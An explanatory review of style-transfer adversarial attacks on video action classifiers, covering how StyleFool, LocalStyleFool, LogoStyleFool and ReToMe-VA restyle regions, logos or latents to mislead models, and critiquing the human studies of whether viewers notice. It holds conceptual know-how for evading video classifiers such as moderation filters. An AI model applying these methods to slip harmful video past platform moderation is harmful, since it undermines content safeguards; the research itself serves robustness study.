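Even a well-chosen style image can make part of a frame look unnatural, because the style loss doesn't distinguish a face from the lawn behind it. If the style image has a lot of green, some of that green may end up on people's skin. *LocalStyleFool*, by Cao and colleagues, restyles selected regions instead of the whole frame.

The program uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to divide the first frame into regions. It works on the video at its original resolution, because C3D's 112 by 112 pixels are too few for the model to find clean outlines. It then scores each region p by

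score(p) = (1 − α)·importance(p) + α·area(p)

with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1. To estimate importance, the program uses the gradients of ResNet-50, an image classifier that the attacker has a copy of, to map which parts of the frame matter most for its answer. Suppose α is 0.5. A ball with an importance of 1.0 and an area of 0.1 scores 0.55, while a playing field with 0.4 and 1.0 scores 0.70, so the program would restyle the field first. It goes down the ranking until the chosen regions cover a set share of the frame, and a tracking model follows them through the rest of the video.

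The new styles come from the regions of another video, which the program ranks in the same way. Each region of the original gets the style of the region with the same rank in the other video. In a targeted attack, the other video is the one that the classifier assigns to the target class with the highest confidence.

This ranking doesn't match regions by what they show, so if a face ranked first in one video and a lawn ranked first in the other, the face would take its style from the lawn. An additional loss reduces the damage by penalising distortions that a photograph wouldn't have. Restyling fewer regions also reduces the number of possible errors.

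Cao and colleagues tested the scoring on 50 UCF-101 videos. Choosing regions by area alone took over 12% more queries, since the largest region may have little to do with the action. Choosing by importance alone sometimes gave regions so small that the attack became difficult or failed, and the colours tended to look unnatural. With both criteria, *LocalStyleFool* took about as many queries as *StyleFool*, slightly more in some tests and slightly fewer in others.

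### Putting the style in a logo

An attacker can also add a logo to the video and apply the new style only to the logo. This is at best a borderline case of a style change, because the logo is a new object in the scene.

*LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes its own style images, whereas *StyleFool* takes its styles from ordinary footage. The attack fills a small square with random colours, then adjusts it until the classifier gives the target label to a clip filled entirely by an enlarged copy of the square. The square doesn't have to look natural, because nobody will see it. The attack then transfers the square's style to a real logo.

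Next, a small network learns by trial and error to choose a logo, a style, a size and a position. In a targeted attack, its reward is

R = log p(y_t) − μ_a·area − μ_d·distance

where p(y_t) is the classifier's confidence in the target label, the area is that of the logo, and the distance is from the logo to the nearest corner of the frame. Raising the confidence from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to the reward, so the network gains from a bigger logo only if the extra penalty is smaller than that. Without the penalty for distance, the average gap between logo and corner grew from about 14 pixels to 37 in targeted attacks, a third of the way across C3D's frame. The logo could then cover part of the action.

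In the last stage, the program makes more small changes to the pixels inside the logo. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, redesigned this stage and how the style images are made. Their version, the Stylized Logo Attack, raises or lowers the values in a whole square of pixels at once and keeps the change if it helps. The table shows how often each attack fooled C3D on UCF-101 before and after the last stage.

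| Attack | Goal | After choosing and placing the logo | After changing its pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogoStyleFool (l2 version) | Any wrong label | 79% | 98% |
| Stylized Logo Attack | Any wrong label | 80% | 96% |
| LogoStyleFool (l2 version) | A chosen label | 8% | 58% |
| Stylized Logo Attack | A chosen label | 11% | 65% |

A restyled logo in a corner of the frame is usually enough to make the classifier err, but it rarely produces the label the attacker wants. Targeted attacks succeed mostly because of the pixel changes in the last stage, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of style.

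The style still helps the last stage get started. When Tang and colleagues used random style images, the final success rate for a chosen label fell from 65% to 31%. In untargeted attacks, the rate fell only from 96% to 92%, and the attack took fewer queries. The researchers attributed the lower query count to the random style images, which can already mislead the classifier. Targeted attacks were also harder when the classifier had more labels. On Kinetics-400, the Stylized Logo Attack reached the chosen label 39% of the time with C3D and 33% with I3D.

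The logo has the same position and appearance in every frame, so the attack doesn't have to keep a new style consistent as things move. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a static logo may stand out more in a scene with a lot of movement. But many genuine videos have a fixed logo in one corner, so viewers may have no reason to suspect it.

### Changing frames inside an image generator

*ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attacks video classifiers without a style image. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. Small changes to the latent tend to alter details such as the texture of knitted yarn rather than add visible noise.

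The attack first runs the generator backwards, which turns each frame of the video into a partly noisy latent. It then removes the noise again in five steps and adjusts the latent at each one. A surrogate classifier has to judge the result along the way, but it can't make much of a noisy latent. The program therefore predicts what the finished latent would be:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ)·ε) / √αₜ

where xₜ is the current latent, ε is the noise that the generator detects in it, and αₜ sets how much of the original remains at this step. If αₜ is 0.64, a latent value of 1.0 with detected noise of 0.5 gives (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. The program decodes the prediction into a picture, gives it to the surrogate, and follows the gradient towards a wrong answer. A second loss keeps the layout similar to the original by comparing the generator's attention maps, which record how much each part of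 the picture draws on the others.

The early steps set a picture's layout and the later ones fill in its details. Gao and colleagues therefore make only 4 adjustments at the first step, then 6, 8, 10 and 12 at the next four. This puts most of the change in fine detail, where viewers are less likely to notice it.

Treating each frame separately would make the video flicker, since the generator could give the same sweater a different knit in each frame. To prevent this, the program compares small patches, or tokens, across frames and merges the most similar ones before the generator's attention layers process them. A patch of wall that appears in eight frames might be processed once, and the program then copies the result back to all eight. Merging also makes the gradient for one frame depend on the others, which Gao and colleagues expect to make the attack transfer better.

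The test used 400 Kinetics-400 videos, one from each class. The texture changes transferred much better between similar models. With the convolutional network Slow-50 as the surrogate, the altered videos fooled four other convolutional networks 61% to 90% of the time and four transformers 25% to 40% of the time, without any queries to these targets. With the transformer Motionformer as the surrogate, they fooled two other transformers, VTN and TimeSformer, 91% of the time, but most of the convolutional networks less than half the time.

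Gao and colleagues also ran several colour attacks on the same videos, one frame at a time. ReToMe-VA scored 95.6% for smoothness of motion, where higher is better, while *ColorFool* scored 79.4% and the random hue shifts of SAE scored 82.6%. The two lower scores fit the expectation that choosing new random colours for every frame makes a video flicker. ReColorAdv, which starts each frame from its original colours, scored 95.1%, almost as high as ReToMe-VA. Because the scores are for complete attacks, they don't show how much of ReToMe-VA's smoothness comes from merging tokens.

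Another weakness of attacks through a latent is that a slight change to a noisy latent can produce a noticeably different picture. If the program optimises a single weighted sum of likeness and attack strength, it can improve the total by reducing likeness, and the attack then succeeds only because the picture has changed too much. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for still images.

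Jiang and colleagues therefore separate the two goals, much as *StyleFool* separates restyling from the final pixel changes. They first train a small set of extra parameters so that the generator reproduces the original picture even when the picture's latent is slightly inaccurate. They then search for a latent that fools the surrogate. For video, the generator would also have to reproduce the movement between frames.

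## Do viewers notice the change, and do they still understand the video?

Programs that restyle a video can measure how much its pixels or features have changed, but only tests with people can show whether viewers notice the alteration, whether they find the video natural, and whether they still recognise what it shows.

Whether viewers notice a change and whether they still understand the video are separate questions. If an uploader turns a colour clip of a tennis match black and white, viewers will notice but still follow the match easily. A clip in dim light may look natural even though viewers can't tell whether someone is drinking or smoking. The correct label depends only on whether viewers can recognise what is happening, but in the two main studies of restyled video, they answered questions about naturalness and signs of editing instead.

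### The study for *StyleFool*

Cao and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half of them watched 20 clips each, including ten altered ones, and rated how natural each clip was on a five-point scale from "very unnatural" to "very natural". Responses were positive 51% of the time for the altered clips and 57% for the clean ones. The difference had a p-value of 0.07, and the researchers took this as a sign that the altered clips were still comfortable to watch.

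The other 80 people saw ten pairs, each with an altered clip next to its original, and had to say which was real. In 32% of responses they chose the original, and in 31% the altered clip. They called both clips real in 25% and both unreal in 4%, and couldn't judge in the remaining 8%.

The p-value means that if there were no real difference, about 7% of such studies would still give a result at least this far from equality. It doesn't show that viewers found the two sets equally natural, because a small study can produce a p-value like this even when the real difference is large. As a rough guide, if the p-value applied directly to the gap of six percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 12.5 points, which includes both no difference and a gap twice as large as the one observed. The test also treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave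 up to 20 of them.

Fazlija and colleagues explain that a claim of similarity needs an equivalence test. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and then test whether the true difference is smaller than that in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the test is passed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, whether or not the interval includes zero. With their margin of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, an interval from 0.02 to 0.15 passes, while one from −0.1 to 0.4 fails because it extends past 0.2.

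They applied this test to six attacks on photographs, with 346 participants, and none came close to passing. Real photographs scored 1.98 points higher than those altered by SAE's random hue shifts, and 2.72 points higher than those altered by Natural Color Fool. The least conspicuous attack, which used an image generator, still had a gap of 1.11 points. Automated quality measures could not replace these ratings. A ranking that combined eight such measures put Natural Color Fool first, despite its 2.72-point gap.

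These participants were looking for edits. The study's advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and unusual colouring counted as a modification under the instructions. Someone scrolling through videos would probably notice less. The study didn't include *StyleFool*, which searches for colours close to the original's.

### Was 32% worse than guessing?

Viewers answered correctly 32% of the time, which is more than the 20% expected from picking one of the five answers at random. Cao and colleagues describe 32% as much lower than random guessing, but guessing would give 50% only if viewers had to choose one clip from each pair. Viewers could also answer "both real", "both unreal" or "unable to judge".

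Among the responses that did choose one clip, 32 out of every 63, or 51%, were correct. The paper also gives an accuracy of 50.5%, which follows from leaving out the "unable to judge" responses and treating each pair as two separate verdicts. Calling both clips real is then half right, as is calling both unreal:

(2 × 32 + 25 + 4) / (2 × 92) = 50.5%

Viewers therefore did about as well as guessing. If all 80 people answered for all ten pairs, about 500 of the 800 responses chose one clip, and the 51% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that viewers couldn't identify the original, and it supports the researchers' conclusion better than their own comparison does.

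Viewers can see a difference between two clips without being able to tell which is the original. If one clip is warmer than the other, for example, people can easily see that the colours differ and still not know which version came from the camera. To test whether the change is visible, researchers would ask viewers whether the two clips look the same.

### "Observable but imperceptible"

Cao and colleagues call their changes "observable but imperceptible", which is a contradiction if taken literally. They may mean that viewers can see the colours but don't recognise them as a sign of tampering.

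Zhao and colleagues want altered images to be non-suspicious rather than indistinguishable from the original, because people usually see an image without the original beside it. By that reasoning, the naturalness ratings are more relevant to an uploader than the paired test, since viewers rated the clips one at a time.

Zhao and colleagues showed people an original picture with two altered versions below it and asked which version they would rather share. The answers rank the attacks against each other, but they don't show whether anyone would have found the preferred version suspicious on its own.

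### The study for *LocalStyleFool*

Cao and colleagues surveyed 100 people, and kept 97 valid responses, to test whether *LocalStyleFool*'s region-by-region restyling looks better than *StyleFool*'s restyling. The participants rated clean clips and clips altered by three attacks, including one that pastes in patches from other videos. They scored naturalness and consistency, which covers smoothness within a frame and from one frame to the next. The table shows the average scores out of 5.

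| Type of video | Naturalness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 3.60 | 3.92 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| StyleFool | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Patch attack | 2.32 | 1.91 |

*StyleFool* scored 0.54 points below clean video on naturalness and 0.68 below on consistency. The earlier study found no significant difference in naturalness, but these results suggest it wasn't sensitive enough to detect one.

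*LocalStyleFool* came much closer, with a gap of 0.15 points on naturalness. This is within the 0.2 margin that Fazlija and colleagues use, although they chose it for ratings of whether a picture was real or modified. But an equivalence test needs more than the average, and the published results include no standard deviations or confidence intervals. The patch attack may also have raised *LocalStyleFool*'s rating, because a slightly odd colour seems minor after a clip with a large patch covering the action.

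The participants also compared *LocalStyleFool* with each alternative in pairs.

| Paired with | Only LocalStyleFool is real | Only the other is real | Both real | Both unreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack | 51.5% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| StyleFool | 40.2% | 20.6% | 29.9% | 9.3% |
| Clean video | 34.0% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 2.1% |

The near tie with clean video is weaker evidence than the paired test for *StyleFool*. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 97 (33, 36, 26 and 2 in the comparison with clean video), so each participant seems to have given one answer per comparison. Only 69 people chose one clip over the other, and 52% of them chose the clean one. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 64%.

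### Why did clean clips score so low?

Clean video averaged only 3.60 out of 5 for naturalness, and in the earlier study only 15% of responses called clean clips "very natural". Much of the footage in UCF-101 and HMDB-51 is old and low-resolution, which may have lowered these ratings. If clean clips already look poor, an attack has less room to lower their ratings further, which makes the test less sensitive. The gap between clean and altered clips might be larger with sharp, recent footage.

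The altered clips may also have lowered the scores of the clean ones. Fazlija and colleagues had participants rate a mix of real and altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in the studies of four attacks, but only 0.59 and 0.72 in the studies of the other two, which both used image generators. Participants also took longer in those two studies. When fakes are hard to spot, people seem to become suspicious of real images too, so a low score for clean footage could mean either that the footage is poor or that the attack is convincing.

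### Did anyone check understanding?

Neither study by Cao and colleagues reports asking viewers to name the action. The *StyleFool* paper defines naturalness to include preserving the video's meaning, but participants only rated how natural a clip looked. A viewer who mistook a blurred scuba diver for someone in a smoky room could still have given the clip a 5. The researchers inferred that viewers understood the videos, partly from examples they had looked at themselves. That inference is plausible for most colour changes, but they didn't measure viewers' understanding.

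Tang and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding in their work on stylised logos. They showed 50 people pairs of clips, told them which one had been attacked, and asked how much the attack affected the meaning. Participants rated more than half of the altered videos "very unaffected". However, they could use the clean clip to work out what was happening, even if the altered clip alone would have confused them. A logo also leaves most of the frame untouched, so the result provides little evidence about restyling the whole picture.

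A follow-up study by the same team asked viewers separately how hard the logos were to notice and how much they disturbed understanding. Logos in a corner scored 4.2 for difficulty of noticing (5 is very hard) and 2.1 for disturbance (1 is none), while logos in the centre scored 2.7 and 3.8. Viewers rated their own understanding, and someone who has misread a clip may not know it.

Checks on still images often have the same weakness. For *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether two images showed the "same item". This test can catch an attack that replaces the object, but it doesn't show what people would call the altered image if they saw it alone.

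### Studies that ask for a label

It is easy to ask people to label what they see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs covered with geometric patterns into ten categories with over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. However, the sample was tiny and the categories were easy to tell apart.

The most relevant results for video come from research on human vision. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (Kumar and Giese, 2026) tested 22 people on five actions from UCF-101: push-ups, pull-ups, swings, lunges and jumping jacks. On ordinary clips, participants chose the right action 98.9% of the time. The study then replaced the picture with moving noise or dots that followed the original motion, so that a single frame showed almost nothing. Accuracy was still 84.0% with noise and 78.7% with dots, compared with 20% for guessing.

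If people can recognise most of these actions with almost no colour, texture or outline in any one frame, new colours alone are unlikely to prevent recognition. But the task may have been easier because all five actions involve distinctive movements and participants had already seen the ordinary versions of the same clips. Accuracy also fell by 15 to 20 percentage points, so appearance helps too. It probably matters more for telling beer from another drink than for telling a push-up from a lunge.

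The choice of answers can also make a test too easy. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025), people chose from five actions and were right 98% of the time with the original videos, 94% when they saw only the body, and 76% when they saw only the background. So a viewer could score well on a restyled clip by recognising a swimming pool, even if they could not see what the swimmer was doing.

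None of these experiments had people label a restyled or colour-attacked video. Together, they make it likely that viewers would recognise most everyday actions after such a change, but they can't show how many of the reported successful attacks used clips that viewers would misread.

### What an adequate test would measure

A fair test of understanding must show each person only one version of a picture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, using photographs with colour, texture or shape cues removed. Their 20 participants chose from 16 categories or pressed a "not clear" button. For an attacked video, the choices should also include the classifier's wrong label and a few similar actions. Otherwise, if the classifier labels a video of a scuba diver "smoking hookah", viewers who agree can't choose that label.

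*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) altered pictures in exercise questions to mislead AI models that students might use to cheat. Each assessor saw either the clean or the altered version of a question, without knowing which, and estimated the probability of the response that the alteration was meant to produce. The average estimate was 2.75 percentage points higher for the altered versions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.6 to 3.9 points. The alteration therefore had a small effect on people's answers, and reporting its size lets readers judge whether it matters.

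The same approach would work for video. Suppose viewers name the action correctly 95% of the time for both versions, and researchers want to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. They would need about 410 independent answers per version for a 90% chance of doing so. In practice they would need more, because answers from the same person or about the same clip tend to be alike. The naturalness test for *StyleFool* collected up to 800 ratings of each kind, and that many answers to "What is the person doing?" might have been enough.

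Researchers should also report the results for each clip. Fazlija and colleagues' proposed definition requires only that the most common human label stays the same. If 95% of viewers recognise the original and 40% recognise the altered version, the clip can still pass as long as each wrong answer is less common than the right one. An average over all clips could hide a few such drops in recognition, and those may be the clips on which the attack succeeded.

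A separate group of viewers is needed to test whether people notice the change, because asking about editing makes them look for it. They could watch the clips as they would on a video platform and then say whether anything seemed odd. Some clips should be untouched and others should have ordinary filters, because an uploader only needs the attack to look no more suspicious than a normal filter. Viewers would also need a colour vision test. When Fazlija and colleagues tested SAE, 17 of the 128 people they invited failed one, although all had said they weren't colour-blind. Some probably hadn't paid attention, which is another reason to exclude them. Their whole study cost about £215 per attack.

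## Why does a change of style mislead models more than people?

A white shirt looks white both in daylight and under a yellowish lamp, although different light reaches the eye. Psychologists call this colour constancy. The visual system partly corrects for the colour of the lighting, and one way it can do so is by comparing surfaces. Suppose the shirt reflects twice as much red, green and blue light as the wall behind it. If the lighting then loses half its blue, both surfaces send half as much blue to the eye, but the shirt still sends twice as much as the wall.

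Colour constancy helps viewers cope with a grade that makes a whole clip warmer or dimmer, because lamps and clouds have the same effect. It helps much less with a hue shift that turns red into green and green into blue, which no ordinary lamp could do. Viewers then have to recognise the action from shapes and movement.

People do rely on colour when it is a good clue. Oliva and Schyns (2000), in *Diagnostic Colors Mediate Scene Recognition*, showed people scenes in normal colours, false colours and grey. Normal colours made scenes with a typical colour, such as forests and coasts, easier to recognise, and false colours made them harder. Colour made little difference for city streets and rooms, which can be almost any colour. Most everyday actions, such as juggling, also have no typical colour. Scuba diving is an exception, so removing the blue from a clip of it makes it harder for people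 to recognise too.

### Recognising an action from movement

People can recognise a person by movement even when they can't see the body. In *Visual Perception of Biological Motion and a Model for Its Analysis*, Johansson (1973) showed people a few bright dots that marked the main joints of someone moving in the dark. A single frame looked like a random scatter, but viewers saw a person as soon as the dots moved.

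*Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (Ilic, Pock and Wildes, 2022) did something similar with the YouTube clips in UCF-101. Their program estimates a clip's optical flow, which is how far and in what direction each pixel seems to move between frames. It then fills a frame with random coloured noise and moves the noise along the same paths. Each frame on its own looks like television static, but when the video plays, the noise moves as the person did.

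To check that single noise frames did not reveal the action, the researchers trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on individual frames. It recognised the action in 65.6% of ordinary frames but only 1.1% of noise frames, about the same as guessing at random among 101 actions.

Ten people practised on ordinary clips and noise clips of five actions that ResNet-50 often confused with each other. They then recognised the action in 98.9% of the ordinary clips and 89.8% of the noise clips. They made mistakes most often on clips where the camera panned or zoomed suddenly.

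The existing networks did much worse, although they too had trained on noise clips. The best, X3D-M, scored 98.8% on ordinary clips and 71.5% on noise. A transformer called MViT fell from 95.1% to 22.2%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

Ilic and colleagues then built a network, E2S-X3D, in which one half processes the picture and the other processes the optical flow. It scored 90.8% on noise clips, about the same as people. When they fed the picture to both halves instead, accuracy on the noise versions of all 101 actions fell by 30.7 percentage points, so the improvement came from the optical flow and not just from having a second half.

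A platform can't train its classifier on an attacker's new style in advance, so performance without that training matters more. Kumar and Giese tested this by training both people and networks only on ordinary clips. They also made a harder version with 500 sparse dots, where each dot disappears after eight frames and another appears elsewhere, so the person no longer stands out against a still background.

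The table combines the two studies. SlowFast is a network that processes a clip at two frame rates.

| | Noise, with practice | Noise, without practice | Dots, without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.8% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| E2S-X3D | 90.8% | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| SlowFast | 70.2% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| I3D | 55.1% | 33.7% | 23.0% |

The first column comes from Ilic and colleagues and the others from Kumar and Giese. The two studies used different participants and trained the networks differently, so small gaps between columns mean little. But people scored only 6 points lower without practice, while E2S-X3D scored 38 points lower. E2S-X3D can learn to recognise these actions from movement, but it doesn't reliably learn to do so from ordinary videos.

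Kumar and Giese tested the two halves of their network separately, and the results suggest why a change of style misleads models. The half that processes the picture scored 95.5% on ordinary clips but 24.9% on noise, while the half that processes optical flow scored 76.9% on ordinary clips and 67.6% on noise. A network can therefore do very well on ordinary videos from appearance alone, so training does little to make it learn about movement.

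With both halves, the network scored 68.4% on noise and 64.3% on dots, closer to people than any other network in the study. Part of the improvement came from a step that imitates people's tendency to group things that move together. In each patch of nine by nine pixels, the program represents the direction of every pixel's movement as an arrow of length 1, then averages the arrows. If they all point the same way, the average also has length 1, but arrows in opposite directions cancel out. The program suppresses movement where the average is short, which removes much of the flicker from the random dots. Without this step, accuracy on dots fell to 33.5%.

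These comparisons favour people in some ways. Participants could watch a clip repeatedly for up to 30 seconds and may have improved during the test, whereas the networks couldn't learn from the test clips. Removing appearance altogether is also far more drastic than changing a clip's style, which leaves most outlines in place. The results show that people can use other information when colour and texture become unreliable, but they don't show how often a restyled clip would fool a network.

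### What classifiers learn from appearance

ResNet-50 reaches 65.6% accuracy on UCF-101 from a single frame. Often the setting gives the action away, as a pool does for swimming. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, people recognised actions better from the body alone than from the background alone. Ordinary networks were almost as accurate with the body removed as with the full picture, but fell to chance when only the body remained. An attack that restyles a lawn or a swimming pool may therefore change the part of the picture the classifier relies on most.

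A change of style may also mislead models more than people because models rely more on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually identified the shape ("cat"), while standard image networks more often identified the texture ("elephant"). Style transfer replaces textures and keeps shapes, so it would be a natural way to mislead these networks.

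Burgert and colleagues dispute this interpretation. A picture with conflicting clues shows which clue a network prefers, but not how well the network would do with only one of them. When they weakened one clue at a time, they found that the networks relied mainly on local shapes, such as small pieces of outline. Style transfer could mislead such networks too, because it often disturbs fine edges as well as texture.

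Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured the role of appearance in video networks directly. They made two kinds of pairs of clips. In a dynamic pair, both clips have the same movement but different artistic styles. In a static pair, the frames look the same but are in a different order. The researchers then measured how strongly a network's features correlated within each kind of pair, and converted the correlations into shares:

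static share = e^S_static / (e^S_static + e^S_dynamic + e¹)

where S_static and S_dynamic are the two correlations. The last term represents a pair of identical clips, which have a correlation of 1. The dynamic share has e^S_dynamic on top instead.

They applied this to the last layer of SlowOnly, a network that takes eight frames spread across a clip. After training on Kinetics-400, it had a static share of 38.4% and a dynamic share of 21.4%. The formula makes the difference look smaller than it is, since these shares imply correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic pairs. Shuffling the frames therefore barely changed the network's features, while changing the style altered them a great deal.

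The training data made a large difference. Something-Something v2 has labels that can't be told apart from a single frame, such as moving an object from left to right and moving it from right to left. A SlowOnly network trained on it had a static share of 30.7% and a dynamic share of 28.2%, which imply correlations of about 0.71 and 0.62. Training on this dataset made the network's features change more when the frames were out of order and less when the style was different.

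A dataset's designers can also misjudge how much movement it requires. Diving48's creators intended it to test the understanding of movement, and its competition dives may differ by only a single flip or rotation. Yet after training on it, SlowOnly's shares were 34.0% static and 23.1% dynamic, closer to those for Kinetics than for Something-Something.

Kowal and colleagues used artistic styles, which change a video more noticeably than the closely matched colours in *StyleFool*. A change in a network's features also doesn't always change the label it predicts. But if the features depend this much on style, restyling a clip has a good chance of changing the predicted label.

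### How much do ordinary changes matter?

Videos also lose colour or contrast without anyone trying to fool a classifier. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, applied 12 common kinds of damage to videos, each at five strengths. They chose the settings in advance, without adjusting them to any classifier. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two classifiers lost, averaged over the five strengths. The Kinetics tests used 200 of that dataset's actions, and the Something-Something tests used 87.

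| Change | I3D, Kinetics | TimeSformer, Kinetics | I3D, Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Saturation | 13.0 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Contrast | 24.2 | 19.5 | 12.2 |
| Motion blur | 14.0 | 11.4 | 22.2 |
| Different frame rate | 1.6 | 1.1 | 9.5 |

On Kinetics, I3D had an accuracy of 70.5% and TimeSformer 82.2% before any changes to the videos. Changing the frame rate hardly affected either classifier, but changing the saturation lowered the accuracy of each by about 13 points. On Something-Something, where I3D started at 58.5%, it lost less accuracy from changes in colour and more from changes that disturb movement. This fits the results of Kowal and colleagues, since a classifier loses the most accuracy when a change affects the clues it learned to use in training.

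Yi and colleagues didn't measure how well people recognise the damaged videos. Strong blur or very low contrast could also hide the action from viewers, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect a difference between people and models. Moderate changes in saturation are less likely to hide the action, because viewers can follow most actions in black and white.

### How much of the damage needs an adversary?

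Style transfer alone often fools a classifier. Cao and colleagues report that in untargeted attacks, over 50% of the UCF-101 clips restyled by *StyleFool* fooled C3D before any further changes were made. The program had picked each style only by colour, without using C3D, so these attacks succeeded without a search for the classifier's weak points.

The search did matter for the other clips. The attacks averaged 3,811 queries per clip, counting the clips that needed only one query to confirm that the attack worked. If half the clips needed one query, the other half needed about 7,600 on average.

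Cao and colleagues found much the same with *LocalStyleFool*, which restyles selected regions of a video. The new style alone fooled the classifier in 53% of untargeted attacks on average, and in 81.3% of those on R3D, a 3D convolutional network, with clips from Kinetics-700. The attacker chose the regions with an image classifier and took their new styles from a random video of another action, so again did not fit anything to the target model.

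R3D labels only 63.1% of unaltered Kinetics-700 clips correctly, so some of the attack's apparent successes may be clips that it already mislabelled. If the attack included such clips, and they all remained errors, restyling raised the error rate by about 44 percentage points. That is still a large effect, equal to about 70% of the clips that R3D would otherwise have labelled correctly. For C3D on UCF-101, where accuracy is 84.9%, the same calculation turns a 50% success rate into an increase of about 35 points.

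The number of labels also affects how often these attacks succeed. When a classifier chooses among 700 actions, a small change in its scores can switch a clip to a closely related label. That kind of success is less useful to an attacker who wants a violent video to pass as harmless.

Making a classifier give a label the attacker has chosen is much harder. In *LocalStyleFool*, changing the style alone did this in just over 8% of targeted attacks, even when the style came from a video of the chosen action. Further pixel changes raised the rate to 100%.

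The table extends this comparison to other attacks, using experiments from earlier sections. It shows how often a classifier failed when the changes were chosen without using the classifier and when they were fitted to it.

| Change | Chosen without the classifier | Fitted to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift, CIFAR-10 pictures | Over 14% | 94% |
| Instagram's Nashville filter, photographs | 14% | 91% |
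| Strong flicker, video | 42% | 93% |
| Style transfer, UCF-101 video | Over 50% | 100% |

The rows come from different classifiers and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. For hue and saturation, the first figure is for a single random hue shift and the second is for up to 1,000 trials. The fitted version of style transfer also includes small pixel changes, so style may account for little of its last 50 points.

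### Unfamiliar footage or a search for weak points?

These results support two explanations of why the attacks work. One is distribution shift, meaning the altered clip differs from the videos the classifier was trained on. A red punching bag turned grey may be unfamiliar to the classifier whether or not an attacker changed the colour. The other is that the attacker searches for the particular changes that cause errors, even if the classifier handles most changes of the same kind correctly.

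Distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because changes chosen at random don't work nearly as well as fitted ones, especially for colour grades. The Nashville filter, for example, did most of its damage only when fitted by a search.

About half of the videos restyled without using the classifier still fooled it, and ordinary losses of contrast lowered I3D's accuracy by 24 points, so the search is not the whole explanation. Style transfer changes colour and texture together, which takes a clip further from the training data than most colour grades do. Distribution shift therefore seems to account for much of the success of untargeted attacks on video, although forcing a particular wrong label nearly always requires a search.

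The two can also work together. Suppose a classifier's raw score for the correct label is 2.0 higher than for any other, and an unfamiliar style reduces this lead to 0.3. The classifier still chooses the correct label, but the attacker's pixel changes now only have to remove the remaining 0.3. Cao and colleagues found signs of this in *StyleFool*. Confidence in the correct label was about 1.0 for most original clips, and restyling lowered it sharply even when the label didn't change.

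The search also makes the comparison between people and models less even. The attacker tries thousands of versions on the classifier and keeps one that fools it, but the experiments don't test people on versions selected to fool people. If someone could test as many versions on a human viewer, they might find colours and textures that mislead that viewer too. People would probably still do better, given how well they recognise movement without appearance.

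Ordinary corruptions and randomly chosen styles avoid this problem because nobody tuned them to either models or people. Comparing models with people on such clips would give a better estimate of how much more sensitive models are to style in general, but would understate what an attacker can do.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Some newer networks are less easily misled by changes in appearance, but strong restyling still makes models that connect video with language fail. In *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models that match a video to its caption among many others. They altered the videos in 12 ways, each at five strengths. One was style transfer, which used the same style image and settings for every frame to keep the appearance consistent.

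With restyling at its highest strength, CLIP4Clip ranked the right caption first for only 4.8% of videos from the MSR-VTT dataset, its worst result for any of the 12 changes. For comparison, a version of CLIP4Clip tuned on another dataset scored 35.5% on unaltered MSR-VTT videos. A second model, X-Pool, scored 6.6% on restyled videos.

The models scored much higher when the researchers removed parts of a video and reordered the rest, with CLIP4Clip at 32.8% and X-Pool at 33.6%. On ActivityNet, another dataset, CLIP4Clip scored 24.0% on reordered videos and 3.7% on restyled ones. As in the tests by Kowal and colleagues, changing the style reduced performance far more than changing the order.

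Zhang and colleagues also found that, when videos were noisy, the models often chose the same few wrong captions for unrelated videos. The noise seems to have made different videos look alike to the models. Nobody had searched for noise with this effect, so this is another example of damage from distribution shift.

Finding the exact caption is harder than naming an action, and the strongest styles might make it difficult for people too, but the study didn't include human viewers. CLIP4Clip and X-Pool also date from 2022, so the video-language models of 2026 may respond differently to the same styles.

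There is some evidence of progress from TimeSformer, which kept 86.9% of its original accuracy on Kinetics, averaged over all 12 kinds of damage in the tests by Yi and colleagues, while I3D kept 81.8%. Its design may not be the reason, because it also has far more parameters than the convolutional networks in that study. It is still sensitive to colour, and lost almost as many points as I3D when the saturation changed.

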